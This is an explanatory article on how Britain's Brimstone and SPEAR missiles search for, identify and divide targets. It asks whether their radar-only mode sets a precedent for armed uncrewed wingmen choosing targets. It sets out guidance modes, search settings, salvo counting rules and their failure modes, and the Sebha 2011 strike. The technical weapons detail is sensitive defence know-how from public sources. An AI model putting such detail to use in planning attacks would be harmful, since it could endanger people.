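# Brimstone, SPEAR and uncrewed wingmen: do self-guiding missiles set a precedent for machine target selection?

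## Fire-and-forget missiles, uncrewed wingmen and the question they raise

A fire-and-forget missile is a guided missile that needs no help from the launching aircraft after launch. Usually a person has picked its target beforehand. But a pilot can launch Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that entered service with Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) in 2005, towards ground that the pilot cannot see, and the missile's own radar will find a vehicle there to hit. Several air forces also want uncrewed wingmen, which are aircraft with no pilot on board that fly with a crewed fighter, take tasks from its pilot and may carry weapons. Some people argue that if armed forces already let a missile pick out a tank, they have conceded the principle of letting machines select targets, and that an armed wingman would merely extend it.

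Two attacks show what they mean. In the first, a pilot learns from another aircraft that enemy tanks are moving through a valley beyond a ridge. The pilot enters the coordinates of the valley floor, launches one missile and turns away. Within about a minute, the missile crosses the ridge, detects a tank beside the road with its radar and hits it, though no person chose that tank over the one behind it.

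In the second attack, a pilot gets the same report but has an uncrewed aircraft armed with missiles flying alongside. The pilot sends it to the same valley with the same instruction to find a tank and attack it. The aircraft crosses the ridge, searches, finds a tank beside the road and fires. Again, no person chose that particular tank. The aircraft then flies home.

The second scene is imaginary, but the first follows a procedure that Brimstone's designers built in from the start. The RAF calls it indirect attack, according to a description reproduced by Think Defence, a British website on military equipment. The crew launches the missile while the targets and their position are out of the aircraft's sight. In a direct attack, the pilot selects the target through an onboard sighting system.

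### The steps of an attack

In an attack, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, choose it over other suitable objects, authorise the attack, release the weapon, guide it and hit the target. Military manuals divide the sequence differently; the American armed forces teach find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The first list divides the middle of the sequence more finely because people disagree about self-guiding missiles at those steps, while hardly anyone objects to a missile steering itself.

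Who performs each step depends on the type of guidance:

| Step | Laser-guided weapon | Coordinate-guided weapon | Self-searching weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person | Person, sometimes days earlier | Person knows or suspects that targets are in an area; weapon finds the particular vehicle |
| Identify | Person | Person | Weapon, by comparison with a stored description |
| Choose | Person | Person | Person sets the area and the kind of target; weapon settles on the vehicle |
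| Authorise | Person | Person | Person, before anyone knows which vehicle it will be |
| Release | Person | Person | Person |
| Guide | Weapon, towards a laser spot that a person holds on the target | Weapon | Weapon |
| Hit | Weapon | Weapon | Weapon |

With a laser-guided weapon, a person in the aircraft or on the ground points a laser at the target. The weapon's seeker, the sensor and processor in its nose, detects the reflected light, and the weapon steers towards it. The weapon does not need to distinguish a tank from a barn. If a bus pulls up beside the tank in the last seconds, the person can move the laser spot to an empty field, and the weapon will follow it if it has enough time and height left.

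A coordinate-guided weapon works out its own position from satellite signals or motion sensors and steers to a point on the map that a person has entered. The basic version does not sense the target, so if a tank has driven off, the weapon hits the place where the tank was. Coordinates therefore suit bridges and bunkers better than vehicles. The weapon is fire-and-forget because the crew can leave as soon as they launch it, but it does not select a target.

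A self-searching weapon carries a seeker that can detect vehicles without anyone marking them. People limit what it can attack by setting a search area and a target profile in advance. The search area is the ground within which the weapon may look for and accept a target. The target profile is a stored description, such as a radar signature, that an object must match. Brimstone's radar compares what it detects with a library of such signatures.

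The main novelty of a self-searching weapon is the order of the steps. With laser or coordinate guidance, a person finds, identifies and chooses the object (or the spot it stands on) before anyone authorises the attack. With a self-searching weapon, the particular vehicle is found, identified and chosen only after authorisation and release, when the pilot may already be flying away. The pilot approves a place and a description without knowing which tank will fit them.

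A single missile can belong in more than one column of the table. Since 2008 the RAF has had a version of Brimstone with a laser seeker added to the radar. According to Think Defence, the crew can set it from the cockpit to use the laser alone, both together, or the radar alone with no person holding a laser spot on the target (radar-only mode). Whether Brimstone chooses its own targets therefore depends on the mode and the kind of attack.

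### Lock-on, and what fire-and-forget leaves open

Lock-on is the moment at which a seeker has detected a target and begins to track it. It can come before launch or after.

In lock-on before launch, the seeker starts tracking the target before the missile leaves its rail or tube. With the American Javelin anti-tank missile, a familiar example, a soldier frames a vehicle in the sight, waits for the seeker to lock, fires and takes cover. The missile then guides itself, which makes it fire-and-forget, but the soldier clearly chose the target.

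In lock-on after launch, the missile flies on autopilot towards a point before its seeker begins to look for a target. Some missiles that lock on this way pick their own targets, including the one in the valley, which had to lock on after launch because the ridge was in the way. But a helicopter crew can also fire a laser-guided Hellfire missile from behind a hill while a soldier on the far side points a laser at a tank. The missile then locks on in flight to the laser light reflected from the tank that the soldier chose.

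In early Brimstone trials at the China Lake range in California in October 2005, crews fired 31 of the original radar-only missiles at tanks, self-propelled guns and armoured personnel carriers, and 30 hit. These missiles had no laser seeker and needed no help after release, but people still chose the targets. Think Defence quotes an account in which the pilots recognised the targets by eye and designated them through the head-up display, or used a thermal-imaging pod. The missile still has to find the designated vehicle with its own radar and might mistake a neighbouring one for it, but that would be a failure to carry out a person's choice.

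"Fire-and-forget" describes whether the launching crew has to keep supporting the missile after launch, and "lock-on after launch" describes when the seeker starts tracking. Neither term shows who chose the target, which depends on whether anybody had singled out that object and before which step.

Air forces wanted fire-and-forget missiles largely to protect their crews. A crew that has to keep a laser on a tank must stay within sight of it, and so within range of its defences. The cluster bomb that Brimstone replaced exposed crews even more, because the aircraft had to fly more or less over the target to drop it. In 1992, the year after Iraqi defences shot down RAF Tornados, the Ministry of Defence reissued its requirement for an anti-armour weapon. It asked for a completely autonomous weapon that worked by day and night, in any weather, and that a crew could release from a safe distance.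 Five designs competed, and Brimstone won in 1996. In Think Defence's judgement, it won solely on the survival of aircraft and crew.

### Uncrewed wingmen

An uncrewed wingman is an aircraft that, unlike a missile, is meant to come back. It flies itself, and the fighter pilot gives it tasks such as scouting ahead, jamming a radar or carrying extra missiles. Examples include Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, developed in Australia, and the prototypes in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. European planners also speak of remote carriers, a wider group that includes expendable craft the size of a missile.

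A wingman differs from the remotely piloted aircraft that air forces have flown for decades, in which a crew on the ground controls the aircraft, its cameras and its weapons over a data link. The RAF's Protector is remotely piloted. In October 2026 the Ministry of Defence said that Protector had operational clearances to use Brimstone 3, the newest version of the missile. An uncrewed aircraft can therefore already carry a missile that can search for targets itself, though a human crew still decides whether Protector releases it.

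The term "wingman" doesn't specify who chooses the targets. One wingman might carry no weapons. Another might find a tank, send its picture to the fighter and wait for the pilot's decision. A third might do what the aircraft in the valley did, and the argument from precedent is about this kind.

In Europe, plans for uncrewed wingmen have mostly been tied to plans for new fighters, which changed considerably in 2026. The Franco-German-Spanish Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was to link a crewed fighter with supporting drones through a secure network, the "combat cloud". Rinke (2026), in *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*, reported in June that the French and German leaders had agreed to scrap the fighter after long disputes over control and specifications, and that the remaining parts might keep the FCAS name. France is still funding drone wingmen, now along with a new version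 of its Rafale fighter, according to Newdick (2026), in *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project*. The British-Italian-Japanese Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) is continuing. Kington (2026), in *Multibillion-dollar contract secures ‘major step forward’ for GCAP fighter jet*, described an 18-month development contract worth £4.6 billion, which the three governments gave to the industrial consortium Edgewing in July, with delivery planned for 2035. Germany may join GCAP. Its chancellor repeated his interest in Rome on 30 November and Italy's prime minister welcomed it, as the Jiji news agency reported in *Italian PM Welcomes Germany's Consideration to Join GCAP* (2026). The terms are unsettled. Jiji mentioned reports that Italy's defence minister had proposed only observer status, but Kington (2026), in *Italy backs rapid German membership path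 into GCAP fighter program*, reported that Italy denied opposing full partnership. Germany is also considering building a fighter with Sweden, and its defence minister expects a decision in principle by the end of March 2027, according to the aviation site aero.de in *Pistorius* (2026).

### The argument from precedent

Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a robotics researcher and former chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence, supports the first half of the argument. In June 2023 he told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that Britain in effect had an autonomous torpedo in 1897, because nobody controlled it after release (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He said modern missiles are almost necessarily autonomous, since events move too fast for anyone to intervene. Autonomous weapons, he argued, have been in use for a very long time and are "not a new problem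 at all".

One member, Lord Browne, asked whether that also covered systems that keep learning and may answer the same question differently from one day to the next. Durrant-Whyte thought it did, describing a line of development that might be steep but was straight. The other witness was Lord Sedwill, a former national security adviser who declared a seat on the board of BAE Systems. Sedwill accepted that autonomous weapons have a long history, but thought that handing a whole command and control system to an algorithm would be qualitatively different from using individual autonomous weapons. Neither witness was discussing wingmen in these exchanges. An armed wingman doesn't fit neatly into either of Sedwill's cases, because it is more than a single munition but much less than a national missile defence.

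Applied to wingmen, the argument is that armed forces have already accepted that a machine may select a target, because they use missiles that pick out their own targets within an area set by a person. On this view, a wingman that searches an area and picks out a target does the same thing with a different vehicle, so it raises no new question of principle.

For this to work, all of the following would have to be true:

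- **The missile selects its target, in the sense that matters to people who object to machines selecting targets.** Someone could reply that the pilot made the selection by setting the area and the kind of vehicle, and that the missile only carried it out.
- **Governments and armed forces have accepted the missile's doing so.** Buying a missile with such a mode is some evidence of that. Commanders' willingness to use the mode would be better evidence.
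- **What they accepted was a general principle.** They might have accepted something much narrower, say an attack on armoured vehicles in a small area within a minute or so of launch.
- **The wingman is like the missile in whatever respects made the missile acceptable.** A wingman can search for longer and over more ground, and it can come back and go out again. Whether any of this counts depends on why people accepted the missile in the first place.
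- **Having accepted the missile is a reason to accept the wingman.** Someone could grant everything above and conclude instead that accepting the missile was a mistake.

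## How Brimstone and SPEAR find and choose targets

People set the limits of an indirect Brimstone attack by specifying the target's latitude, longitude and altitude; the distances at which the missile starts searching, stops searching and destroys itself; and the attack mode, which governs how several missiles share out targets. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, a 2006 briefing by Mulholland, then weapons leader of an RAF squadron, lists these values. Think Defence describes the pilot entering them or receiving the target area from outside the aircraft. Mulholland's slide marks manual entry as a future feature, so in 2006 the values probably came from mission planning on the ground.

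### An indirect attack, step by step

Suppose that the pilot behind the ridge launches 7 km from the tanks' reported position, and that friendly troops hold the first 5 km of ground. The crew might set the search to start at 6 km and stop at 7.5 km, with self-destruction at 8 km. (These distances are invented, but the settings are the real ones.)

The aircraft passes the settings to the missile and releases it. The missile climbs or descends to its cruising height and flies towards the valley on inertial guidance, using motion sensors to track its position. According to the trade website Army Technology, the seeker also helps the missile avoid terrain, so that it can hold a fixed height above the ground. The missile does not search for vehicles while it is over the friendly troops, so it would not attack a tank directly below, whichever side owned it.

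The radar starts searching at 6 km. Mulholland called it a "push-broom" radar. It scans a line of ground across the flight path, ahead of the missile and to each side, and the missile's forward motion sweeps that line over a strip of ground.

Software in the missile compares the echoes from the strip with its library of target signatures. It can reject a house, a tree or a car and carry on. The crew can also confine the missile to a particular area, so that it rejects even a tank outside that area. Airforce Technology, a sister trade site, says such limits reduce the risk to friendly forces, while Army Technology lists them as a way to control collateral damage. They can serve both purposes because they protect anyone outside the area.

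When an object inside the limits matches, the missile tracks and steers towards it. Think Defence adds that the software picks the point of impact to suit the type of target. By then the missile no longer needs the coordinates that the crew entered. Mulholland's diagram of the flight shows the aimpoint and the target's actual position as two different places, because the missile uses the aimpoint to determine where to search and then relies on the echo to determine where to hit.

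If the missile has found no match by 7.5 km, it stops searching, and at 8 km it destroys itself.

Think Defence gives the missile a top speed of Mach 1.8, or about 600 metres per second near the ground. Even if it had slowed to 400 metres per second by the time it reached the valley, it would cover the 1.5 km search distance in less than four seconds.

### What the radar can and cannot tell

Brimstone's radar works at 94 gigahertz (GHz), a much higher frequency than most aircraft radars use. The reason is the missile's narrow body. A radar can separate two objects lying side by side only if its beam is narrow enough to fall on one and miss the other, and the width of the beam depends on the wavelength and the size of the antenna:

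beam width (in radians) ≈ wavelength ÷ antenna diameter

The radar's wavelength is the speed of light divided by its frequency, which at 94 GHz is about 3.2 millimetres. The antenna has to fit inside a missile 180 millimetres across, so the beam is at least about 0.018 radians, or one degree, wide. At a distance of 1 km, a beam of that width is about 18 metres across. A radar at 10 GHz, a common frequency for fighter aircraft, has a wavelength of 30 millimetres. With the same antenna, its beam would be nearly 170 metres across at 1 km, enough to cover several tanks and a farmhouse behind them. It would need an antenna about 1.7 metres wide to match Brimstone's beam.

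Eighteen metres is still more than twice the length of a tank's hull. The patch shrinks as the missile closes in, but the finer detail has to come from measuring distance. Mulholland described the radar as "FMCW", or frequency-modulated continuous wave, which means that it transmits continuously while sweeping its frequency up or down. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has moved on to another frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies shows how far the signal has travelled. The smallest difference in distance that such a radar can resolve is the speed of light divided by twice the range of frequencies in the sweep. MBDA, the European company that makes Brimstone, does not give a figure for the sweep in its data sheets, but a sweep of 500 megahertz, for example, would separate points 30 centimetres apart. It would divide the echo from a seven-metre hull into more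 than twenty slices, some strong and some weak.

According to Army Technology, rain, sleet and fog weaken the short-wavelength signal faster than they weaken an ordinary radar signal. It still gets through smoke and dust that would block the view of an infrared camera.

A radar signature is a pattern of this sort, produced by the size and shape of a vehicle's reflecting surfaces. It could separate a tank from a lorry, since a turret and a flat canvas cover reflect very differently. Mulholland's list of targets that the missile could attack effectively in 2006 consisted of tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and air-defence units. Think Defence also describes algorithms that can identify the type of tank from its echo. Neither MBDA nor the Ministry of Defence appears to have published how close a match must be, or how often the missile misidentifies a lorry or a tractor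 as a military vehicle. Published trial scores count hits on targets, so a missile could score highly on a range that held only tanks without being tested for this error.

Even a classifier that identified every vehicle type correctly could not distinguish friendly vehicles from hostile ones of the same type. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use the T-72 tank, and flags and painted markings make no useful difference to the radar echo. The crew therefore has to choose an area where they believe every armoured vehicle is hostile.

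Surrender is harder, because it can happen after the crew has chosen where the missile will search. Soldiers who climb out of a tank with their hands up do not change its shape. A radar might in principle detect a turret turned to the rear, but no public description of Brimstone mentions the missile treating this, or anything else, as a sign of surrender. A tank that its crew has abandoned, or one that has burned out but kept its shape, may well match the missile's target library too.

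Civilians pose a slightly different problem. If a bus has stopped five metres from a tank, the software may correctly reject the bus and still send the missile into the tank. Public descriptions mention the software rejecting objects as targets, but not holding fire because of what is beside a target. Brimstone's small warhead (Think Defence gives 6.2 kg for the main charge) gives the passengers a better chance of survival than a large bomb would, but someone must have judged beforehand that buses were unlikely to be there.

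That judgement is much safer in a desert than in a town. In 2006 Mulholland still listed seeker algorithms for urban environments under "The Future". Think Defence reports that the library later grew to include targets at sea, but it is not publicly known whether the urban algorithms ever entered service.

### How missiles in a salvo divide the targets

A Tornado could carry twelve Brimstones, and the RAF wanted to destroy several vehicles in one pass. But if a pilot fires six missiles with the same software and settings at a group of tanks, all six might hit the same tank.

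The missiles cannot communicate with each other, so before launch people have to give them a way to divide the targets. Mulholland described three attack modes for doing this. In a point attack, the crew selects the number of missiles, and all of them search the same area. This suits a single target that the crew badly wants to hit.

In an area attack, the crew fires between three and twelve missiles, and each missile generates its own search area from the target position, its place on the aircraft and the order of release. The salvo covers a wide area with little risk of two missiles hitting the same tank, but it can waste missiles. If four tanks are parked in one missile's search area and none in another's, the second missile presumably destroys itself while three of the tanks survive.

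A column attack uses three or six missiles against vehicles strung out along a road. The missiles come in threes because the RAF counts a launcher with three missiles as one weapon. Each missile flies down the column and engages what Mulholland called the "nth target", where n depends on the number of launchers used and the order of release. Army Technology likewise describes a fire-control system that can assign missiles to valid targets in numbered sequence.

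In this example, six missiles attack a column of eight vehicles. From the end that the missiles reach first, the vehicles are two tanks, an armoured personnel carrier, a fuel lorry, a tank, a self-propelled gun, a second personnel carrier and a last tank. The exact counting rule is not public, so the example uses the simplest one, in which missile 1 takes the first valid target, missile 2 takes the second, and so on. Lorries are also assumed not to be valid targets.

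The missiles then hit vehicles 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. The lorry survives because it does not match, and the last tank survives because there are only six missiles. The work divides like this:

| Matter to settle | Outcome | Settled by |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to attack this column | Yes | Crew |
| Number of missiles and attack mode | Six, column attack | Crew |
| Where to start and stop searching, and where to self-destruct | Three distances along the road | Crew |
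| What counts as a valid target | Armoured vehicles, not lorries | People, through the library and settings |
| How to share out the vehicles | Missile 5 takes the fifth valid target | A rule that people wrote, applied to the launcher and release order |
| Which echoes come from vehicles | Eight of them | Each missile separately |
| Whether vehicle 4 is a valid target | No | Each missile that reaches it |
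| Which vehicle missile 5 will hit | Vehicle 6, the self-propelled gun | Missile 5, by counting |
| Where to strike the gun | A point suited to its type | Missile 5 |

The aircraft's crew chose the column, but they did not assign missile 5 to the self-propelled gun and may not have known that the column included one. The column is therefore a target group, a particular set of objects that a person has decided to attack without assigning each weapon its own object. An area attack on ground where tanks are only likely to be has no target group, although the radar and software work in much the same way in both cases.

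The counting rule works only if every missile counts the same targets. Suppose that missile 3's radar misses vehicle 2 because it is in a dip. Missile 3 then counts vehicles 1, 3 and 5, and attacks vehicle 5 as the third target. Missile 4, which has counted correctly, also attacks vehicle 5, and no missile attacks vehicle 3, the personnel carrier. Army Technology claims only that the algorithms "reduce the probability" of two missiles hitting the same target.

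A mistake that all the missiles share has worse consequences. If the fuel lorry produces an echo like a personnel carrier's, every missile that counts that far will include it, because they all carry the same library. Missile 4 will then hit the lorry. Firing more missiles won't correct this kind of error, and no missile can send the others a warning. Wrecks can also cause errors. Missile 2 must keep counting vehicle 1 after missile 1 has hit it, or it will skip a vehicle and attack the third. The designers presumably considered this, but no public account explains what they did.

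### The three guidance modes

Army Technology calls the laser seeker that the RAF added in 2008 a "man-in-the-loop" capability and says its purpose is to reduce collateral damage. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2017) and *Brimstone* (2023) list the same three modes. Both are sales documents, so their claims of "high confidence" in each mode deserve some caution.

Mode 1 uses the laser alone, so the signature library isn't used to choose the target. MBDA recommends this mode for stationary targets that return little or no radar echo, such as a particular window or a patch of wall.

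Mode 2 uses the laser and the radar together against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings. A person chooses the target by pointing the laser at it, and the radar then tracks it. Keeping a laser on a pickup truck moving at 110 km/h is difficult, and if the spot slips onto the road, the missile may follow it there. Al Defaiya's *MBDA’s Brimstone Missile Hits Very Fast Targets* (2013) reproduces MBDA's account of a trial in which the missile picked up the laser reflections, matched the track of the laser spot with a radar track, and used the radar for the final approach.

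MBDA calls Mode 3 "fire-and-forget simultaneous target engagement". It corresponds to the radar-only mode, which a crew can use in a direct or indirect attack.

The newer versions keep all this. Brimstone 2, which entered service in 2016, has an improved seeker, and the UK Ministry of Defence said crews could launch it from about twice the distance of its predecessor. Brimstone 3 adds a better autopilot and a battery that lasts 30 per cent longer. The ministry expected it to reach initial operating capability in November 2026, but Think Defence had found no confirmation by the end of that month. Published figures for the family's range run from 8 to 60 km, and the true range is secret.

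### Can a crew call off a Brimstone?

A crew guiding a Brimstone by laser can steer it away by moving the laser spot. In Mode 2 this presumably works only until the radar takes over, and MBDA does not publish when that happens. Radar-only mode uses no laser spot, so the crew would need a radio link to steer the missile away, and the evidence is fairly strong that Brimstone in RAF service has never had one.

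Brimstone probably has no data link. In 2006 Mulholland listed "Data Link" as a possible future improvement. Army Technology says the missile needs no further interaction with the launch aircraft, which doesn't rule out a link but hardly suggests one. The history of SPEAR, a longer-ranged British missile from the same family, is better evidence. *SPEAR 3*, a page by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says the Ministry of Defence wrote the requirement for that missile in 2009 partly because it wanted a two-way data link for changing the target after launch, along with more range than Brimstone offered. MBDA's August 2023 data sheet for SPEAR advertises a data link and an abort function, while its Brimstone sheet from the same month mentions neither. If customers could call Brimstone off after launch, MBDA would probably say so in a sheet that stresses low collateral damage.

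Two pieces of evidence suggest otherwise. Think Defence's *SPEAR Missile* describes an experimental Brimstone with an added data link and satellite navigation, which led to test firings from a Tornado around 2010 and 2011. This was a research project that fed into SPEAR. A separate CSIS database entry on Brimstone lists a "command fuze", which might suggest that somebody can send the warhead a signal in flight. However, the entry is weak evidence on this kind of detail because it also gives Brimstone a turbojet, when Brimstone has a rocket motor and SPEAR has the turbojet.

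On the public evidence, the settings made before launch are the only control anyone has over a Brimstone once a crew has released it in radar-only mode, though the newest version could have a secret data link. Without one, if a convoy of refugees enters the valley ten seconds after release, the pilot cannot stop or redirect the missile, even if someone radios a warning.

### SPEAR

SPEAR stands for Selective Precision Effects At Range, and the Ministry of Defence calls the missile SPEAR 3 or SPEAR Capability 3. It is as thick as Brimstone, slightly longer and about twice as heavy, with folding wings and a small jet engine. It is mainly meant to let Britain's F-35B fighters attack air defences, vehicles and ships from a distance. Barton (2026), in *Farnborough 2026*, gave its published range as 100 km, while Hughes, in *MBDA discloses development of SPEAR variants*, attributed a figure of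 more than 140 km to MBDA. Think Defence considers the real figure secret.

SPEAR's seeker was developed from Brimstone's and combines a millimetre-wave radar with a laser sensor. Hughes described better processing and a radar that can record images of the target area. CSIS states that the recognition software evaluates those images "without human intervention", as Brimstone's does. In this respect SPEAR refines a process in service since 2005.

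SPEAR flies a little below the speed of sound. At 250 metres per second it would need almost seven minutes to cover 100 km, and in that time a lorry driving at 50 km/h could travel more than 5 km. If the crew could not communicate with the missile in flight, they would have to let it search a very large area or accept that it would often find nothing.

This is why SPEAR has a data link. MBDA's *SPEAR* (2023) claims that operators can send the missile updates in flight, give it a new target or abort the attack. Think Defence adds that someone on the ground can control it through Link 16, the tactical data network that NATO forces use. The refugees in the valley would have a better chance with SPEAR, because a person who heard about them in time could stop the missile.

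It is hard to judge how good that chance is. The link runs both ways, but the sheet does not say that the crew can see the seeker's image of a vehicle and approve the target before impact. Without that image, a pilot could abort only on information from elsewhere, such as a drone's camera or a radio warning. MBDA also does not state how late an abort can arrive and still work, or what the missile does if an enemy jams the link. Jamming is a serious concern for a weapon meant to attack air defences. Ministers have discussed later upgrades but declined to give details because the specific changes are classified, according to UK Defence Journal's *SPEAR 3 integration on F-35B a priority says minister*.

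Crews don't have to use the link. The same data sheet lists fire-and-forget and laser-guided modes alongside the networked one. A SPEAR that a crew launches and leaves alone chooses targets as a Brimstone does, but has a longer flight. Scott (2024) reports in *Farnborough 2024* that MBDA also plans versions that share information with one another in flight, so a future salvo might not need a counting rule fixed in advance.

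SPEAR is not yet in service, and nobody has used it in war. A Typhoon carried out the first guided firing against a target in Sweden in 2024. The missile first flew on an F-35B early in 2026 at a US Navy base in Maryland, with a Royal Navy pilot and four inert missiles, according to DVIDS, the American military's media service. The flight came four years later than planned, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35B conducts flight test with British SPEAR mini-cruise missile* (2026). Testers still had to try out the connection with the aircraft's mission systems and practise jettisoning the missile. In July, Barton reported that MBDA was starting low-rate production during 2026 and wanted the missile certified for British F-35Bs by the end of the year so that full testing could begin.

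The service date has slipped repeatedly from an original target of 2021. In a written answer to Parliament in April, *Cruise Missiles*, the minister Pollard (2026) said that fielding was "targeted" from the financial year 2028-29. The revised programme was still awaiting approval, and *Delayed SPEAR 3 review note set for imminent submission* (UK Defence Journal, 2026) reported that the ministry's confidence in its dates would remain low until approval came. In *SPEAR 3 flies on F-35B for first time*, Jennings (2026) expected the missile on British F-35Bs only in the early 2030s, and a minister had given the same estimate in 2025.

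Aircraft other than the F-35B may carry SPEAR. Barton reported that on 20 July 2026 MBDA signed a memorandum of understanding with the American manufacturer General Atomics to make sure that two uncrewed aircraft can carry and use the missile. They are the MQ-9B, the remotely piloted type that the RAF flies as Protector, and the Gambit 6, an uncrewed wingman.

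## How far the autonomous mode has been used and accepted

In 1981, Britain began looking for the weapon that became Brimstone, with a war in central Europe in mind. According to Think Defence, RAF analysts expected the Soviet Union and its allies to far outnumber NATO's forces. They also expected the war to end in surrender or the use of nuclear weapons before NATO could train new aircrew or receive new aircraft. The RAF would have to fight with the crews it had, each flying several missions against columns with their own anti-aircraft guns.

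Mulholland's 2006 briefing still fitted that war. It put low crew workload first among the requirements. It also quoted Air Chief Marshal Sir Jock Stirrup, who recalled that it would once have taken 21 Jaguar bombers to destroy one Soviet tank and thought one aircraft with Brimstones could now destroy a dozen tanks.

The BL755 cluster bomb, which Brimstone replaced and which had been in service since 1973, did not let pilots choose individual vehicles either. The pilot chose a patch of ground, and the bomblets fell on whatever was there. Several rival designs would have scattered munitions that searched for vehicles with their own infrared or radar sensors on the way down. The American Maverick missile, which a pilot locks onto a particular vehicle before launch, was also a candidate in the 1980s, but it only partly met the requirement. So the ministry was mostly choosing among weapons that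 attack an area. Brimstone could reject a lorry or a tree, which the BL755 could not, so someone who approved it in 1996 could reasonably have seen it as a more selective cluster bomb rather than as a concession that machines may select targets.

Planners could expect few civilians inside a Soviet tank column, though refugees might well have filled the roads around it. The concerns Think Defence records are the survival of aircrew, the safety of friendly troops close to the target and, after the 1991 Gulf War, the work of clearing unexploded bomblets.

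### Afghanistan and the laser seeker

When Brimstone entered service in 2005, the RAF was fighting insurgents in Iraq and would soon be fighting them in Afghanistan. FlightGlobal (2008), an aviation news service, reported that the missile had been a problem for military planners from the start because it used a radar seeker and nobody guided it after launch. In June 2008 Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, then head of the RAF, confirmed that Brimstone would get a new seeker. According to FlightGlobal, this would add a "man-in-the-loop" and reduce the risk of targeting error and collateral damage. The Ministry of Defence gave no details, but said the change would make existing weapons better suited to the environment they were operating in.

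Rules of engagement are orders governing when and how a military may use force. Think Defence says that British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan needed a small guided weapon with a person in the loop to satisfy stringent rules of engagement. A 2018 MBDA data sheet similarly offers the operator-in-the-loop capability as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". Britain keeps its rules secret, and neither Torpy nor the ministry mentioned them in the remarks that FlightGlobal reported. The evidence that the rules kept the radar-only missile out of Afghanistan is therefore fairly good but second-hand.

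The Taliban also had no tank columns. In 2006 the missile was effective only against armoured vehicles and air-defence units, while the RAF wanted to hit buildings, pickup trucks and people. Think Defence quotes Flight Lieutenant James Heeps, who flew the first operational sortie with the laser-equipped missile, over Iraq in December 2008, praising its ability to engage those targets. Even under the most permissive rules, the original missile would have had little to attack. Afghanistan is therefore weaker evidence of distrust than it first seems, although the worry about targeting error does suggest that commanders wanted a person to point at the target.

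Developing the laser version cost about £10 million, compared with £370 million for the original, and converting each missile cost between £35,000 and £45,000. The RAF kept its older missiles, and even after the upgrade most British missiles still had the radar-only seeker, according to Flight International. For more than six years, the RAF had a large stock of missiles that could select target vehicles on their own, but it never fired one in combat.

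### Sebha, 15 September 2011

That changed in Libya, where NATO was carrying out air strikes under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians during the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. At dawn on 15 September 2011, RAF Tornados flew from Italy to Sebha, a desert town about 640 km south of Tripoli, after reports that Gaddafi's troops were shelling civilians there. Think Defence says that two aircraft fired 22 of the radar-only missiles, including 12, a Tornado's full load, in a single salvo.

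*RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, a Ministry of Defence news story from the following day, put the number at "some two-dozen". It reported seven or eight vehicles on fire and said the missiles had most likely destroyed or severely damaged others. CSIS adds that there were no reports of collateral damage.

The choice left to the missiles depends on whether people had already found and identified these vehicles. According to the ministry's story, the Tornado crews fired a salvo because NATO had located a large concentration of armoured vehicles. The story does not mention how NATO located them or whether the crews saw them before firing.

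Other evidence makes it likely that people had identified the group. Two days before the salvo, Tornado crews on patrol had found armoured vehicles in dug-in positions near Sebha and destroyed three of them, according to *RAF Tornados destroy former regime vehicles in Libya* (2011). It isn't clear whether these belonged to the same group. Ritchie, an RAF official historian, writes in *UK Air Power in Operation Unified Protector, Libya 2011* that the overwhelming majority of air strikes needed prior clearance from the operations centre, where staff had to identify the target positively, apply the rules of engagement and estimate the collateral damage. Sebha could have been an exception, but it doesn't look like an improvised attack. Both aircraft carried a type of missile that the RAF had never fired in combat, presumably because somebody already knew what was there.

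The crews probably did not assign each missile its own vehicle. Two people in a Tornado could hardly point out twelve vehicles in one pass, and the ministry said the radar guided each missile to a separate target. Most likely, people chose a target group, and the missiles then detected the vehicles in it and divided them among themselves by a rule fixed before launch.

If so, Sebha shows that the RAF would let missiles divide among themselves a group of vehicles that people had found in the desert, but not that it would send missiles over a ridge to look for tanks that might be there.

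The location also made the attack easier to accept. Gaddafi's side had held Sebha throughout the war, so armour near the town was very probably his. Farther north, as Ritchie notes, the two sides' ground forces resembled each other and many potential targets were in towns. The radar could not have distinguished a rebel tank from a government one there.

A shortage of laser-guided missiles may also have influenced the decision. Ritchie reports that the RAF had to watch its use of the dual-mode version carefully and nearly stopped firing it in Afghanistan during 2011. The stock available for Libya fell to single figures at one point. The ministry did not mention the shortage as a reason for using the older missiles at Sebha.

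It is hard to judge how well the missiles selected their targets. The 22 missiles left seven or eight vehicles burning, about one for every three fired. Some missiles may have hit vehicles that did not burn, or hit the same vehicle as another missile. Others may have found no match and destroyed themselves, and if the group was the one the crews had attacked two days earlier, a few may have homed in on the wrecks. The ministry said its full damage assessment was continuing, but the final result does not appear to be public.

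### What the trials tested

The missile's trial record is much better, and people who call the technology proven often cite it. But the missile did more on its own in some trials than in others. The figures below come from Think Defence, Mulholland and CSIS.

| Trial | What the testers fired, and at what | Hits | What was left to the missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Lake, October 2005 | Original missile, singly and in salvoes of three and six, at tanks, self-propelled guns and personnel carriers | 30 of 31 | Finding the targets that crews had designated |
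| RAF service evaluation, 2005 | Original missile in all attack modes, at stationary and moving targets | 21 of 22 | Probably the division of targets in area and column attacks |
| At sea, May 2013 | Three missiles in radar-only mode, at a formation of five boats | 3 of 3 | Which three boats to hit |
| China Lake, winter 2013–14 | Dual-mode missile from a Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft, at targets including a vehicle moving at 113 km/h | 9 of 9 | Not public |
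| China Lake, February 2016 | Brimstone 2 at structures, a small fast vehicle and targets at the limits of its performance | 10 of 11 | Varied from shot to shot |

The best-known figure is 30 hits from 31 shots, but the crews had already chosen the targets, so it is among the least useful figures for judging whether a missile can select its own.

The RAF's own evaluation is more relevant because it included area and column attacks, in which missiles have to divide the targets among themselves. Mulholland gives the result in a single line on a slide, but does not break it down by mode or say whether there were lorries among the tanks. Some of the 22 shots may also be among the 31 at China Lake, so adding the two scores could count the same missiles twice.

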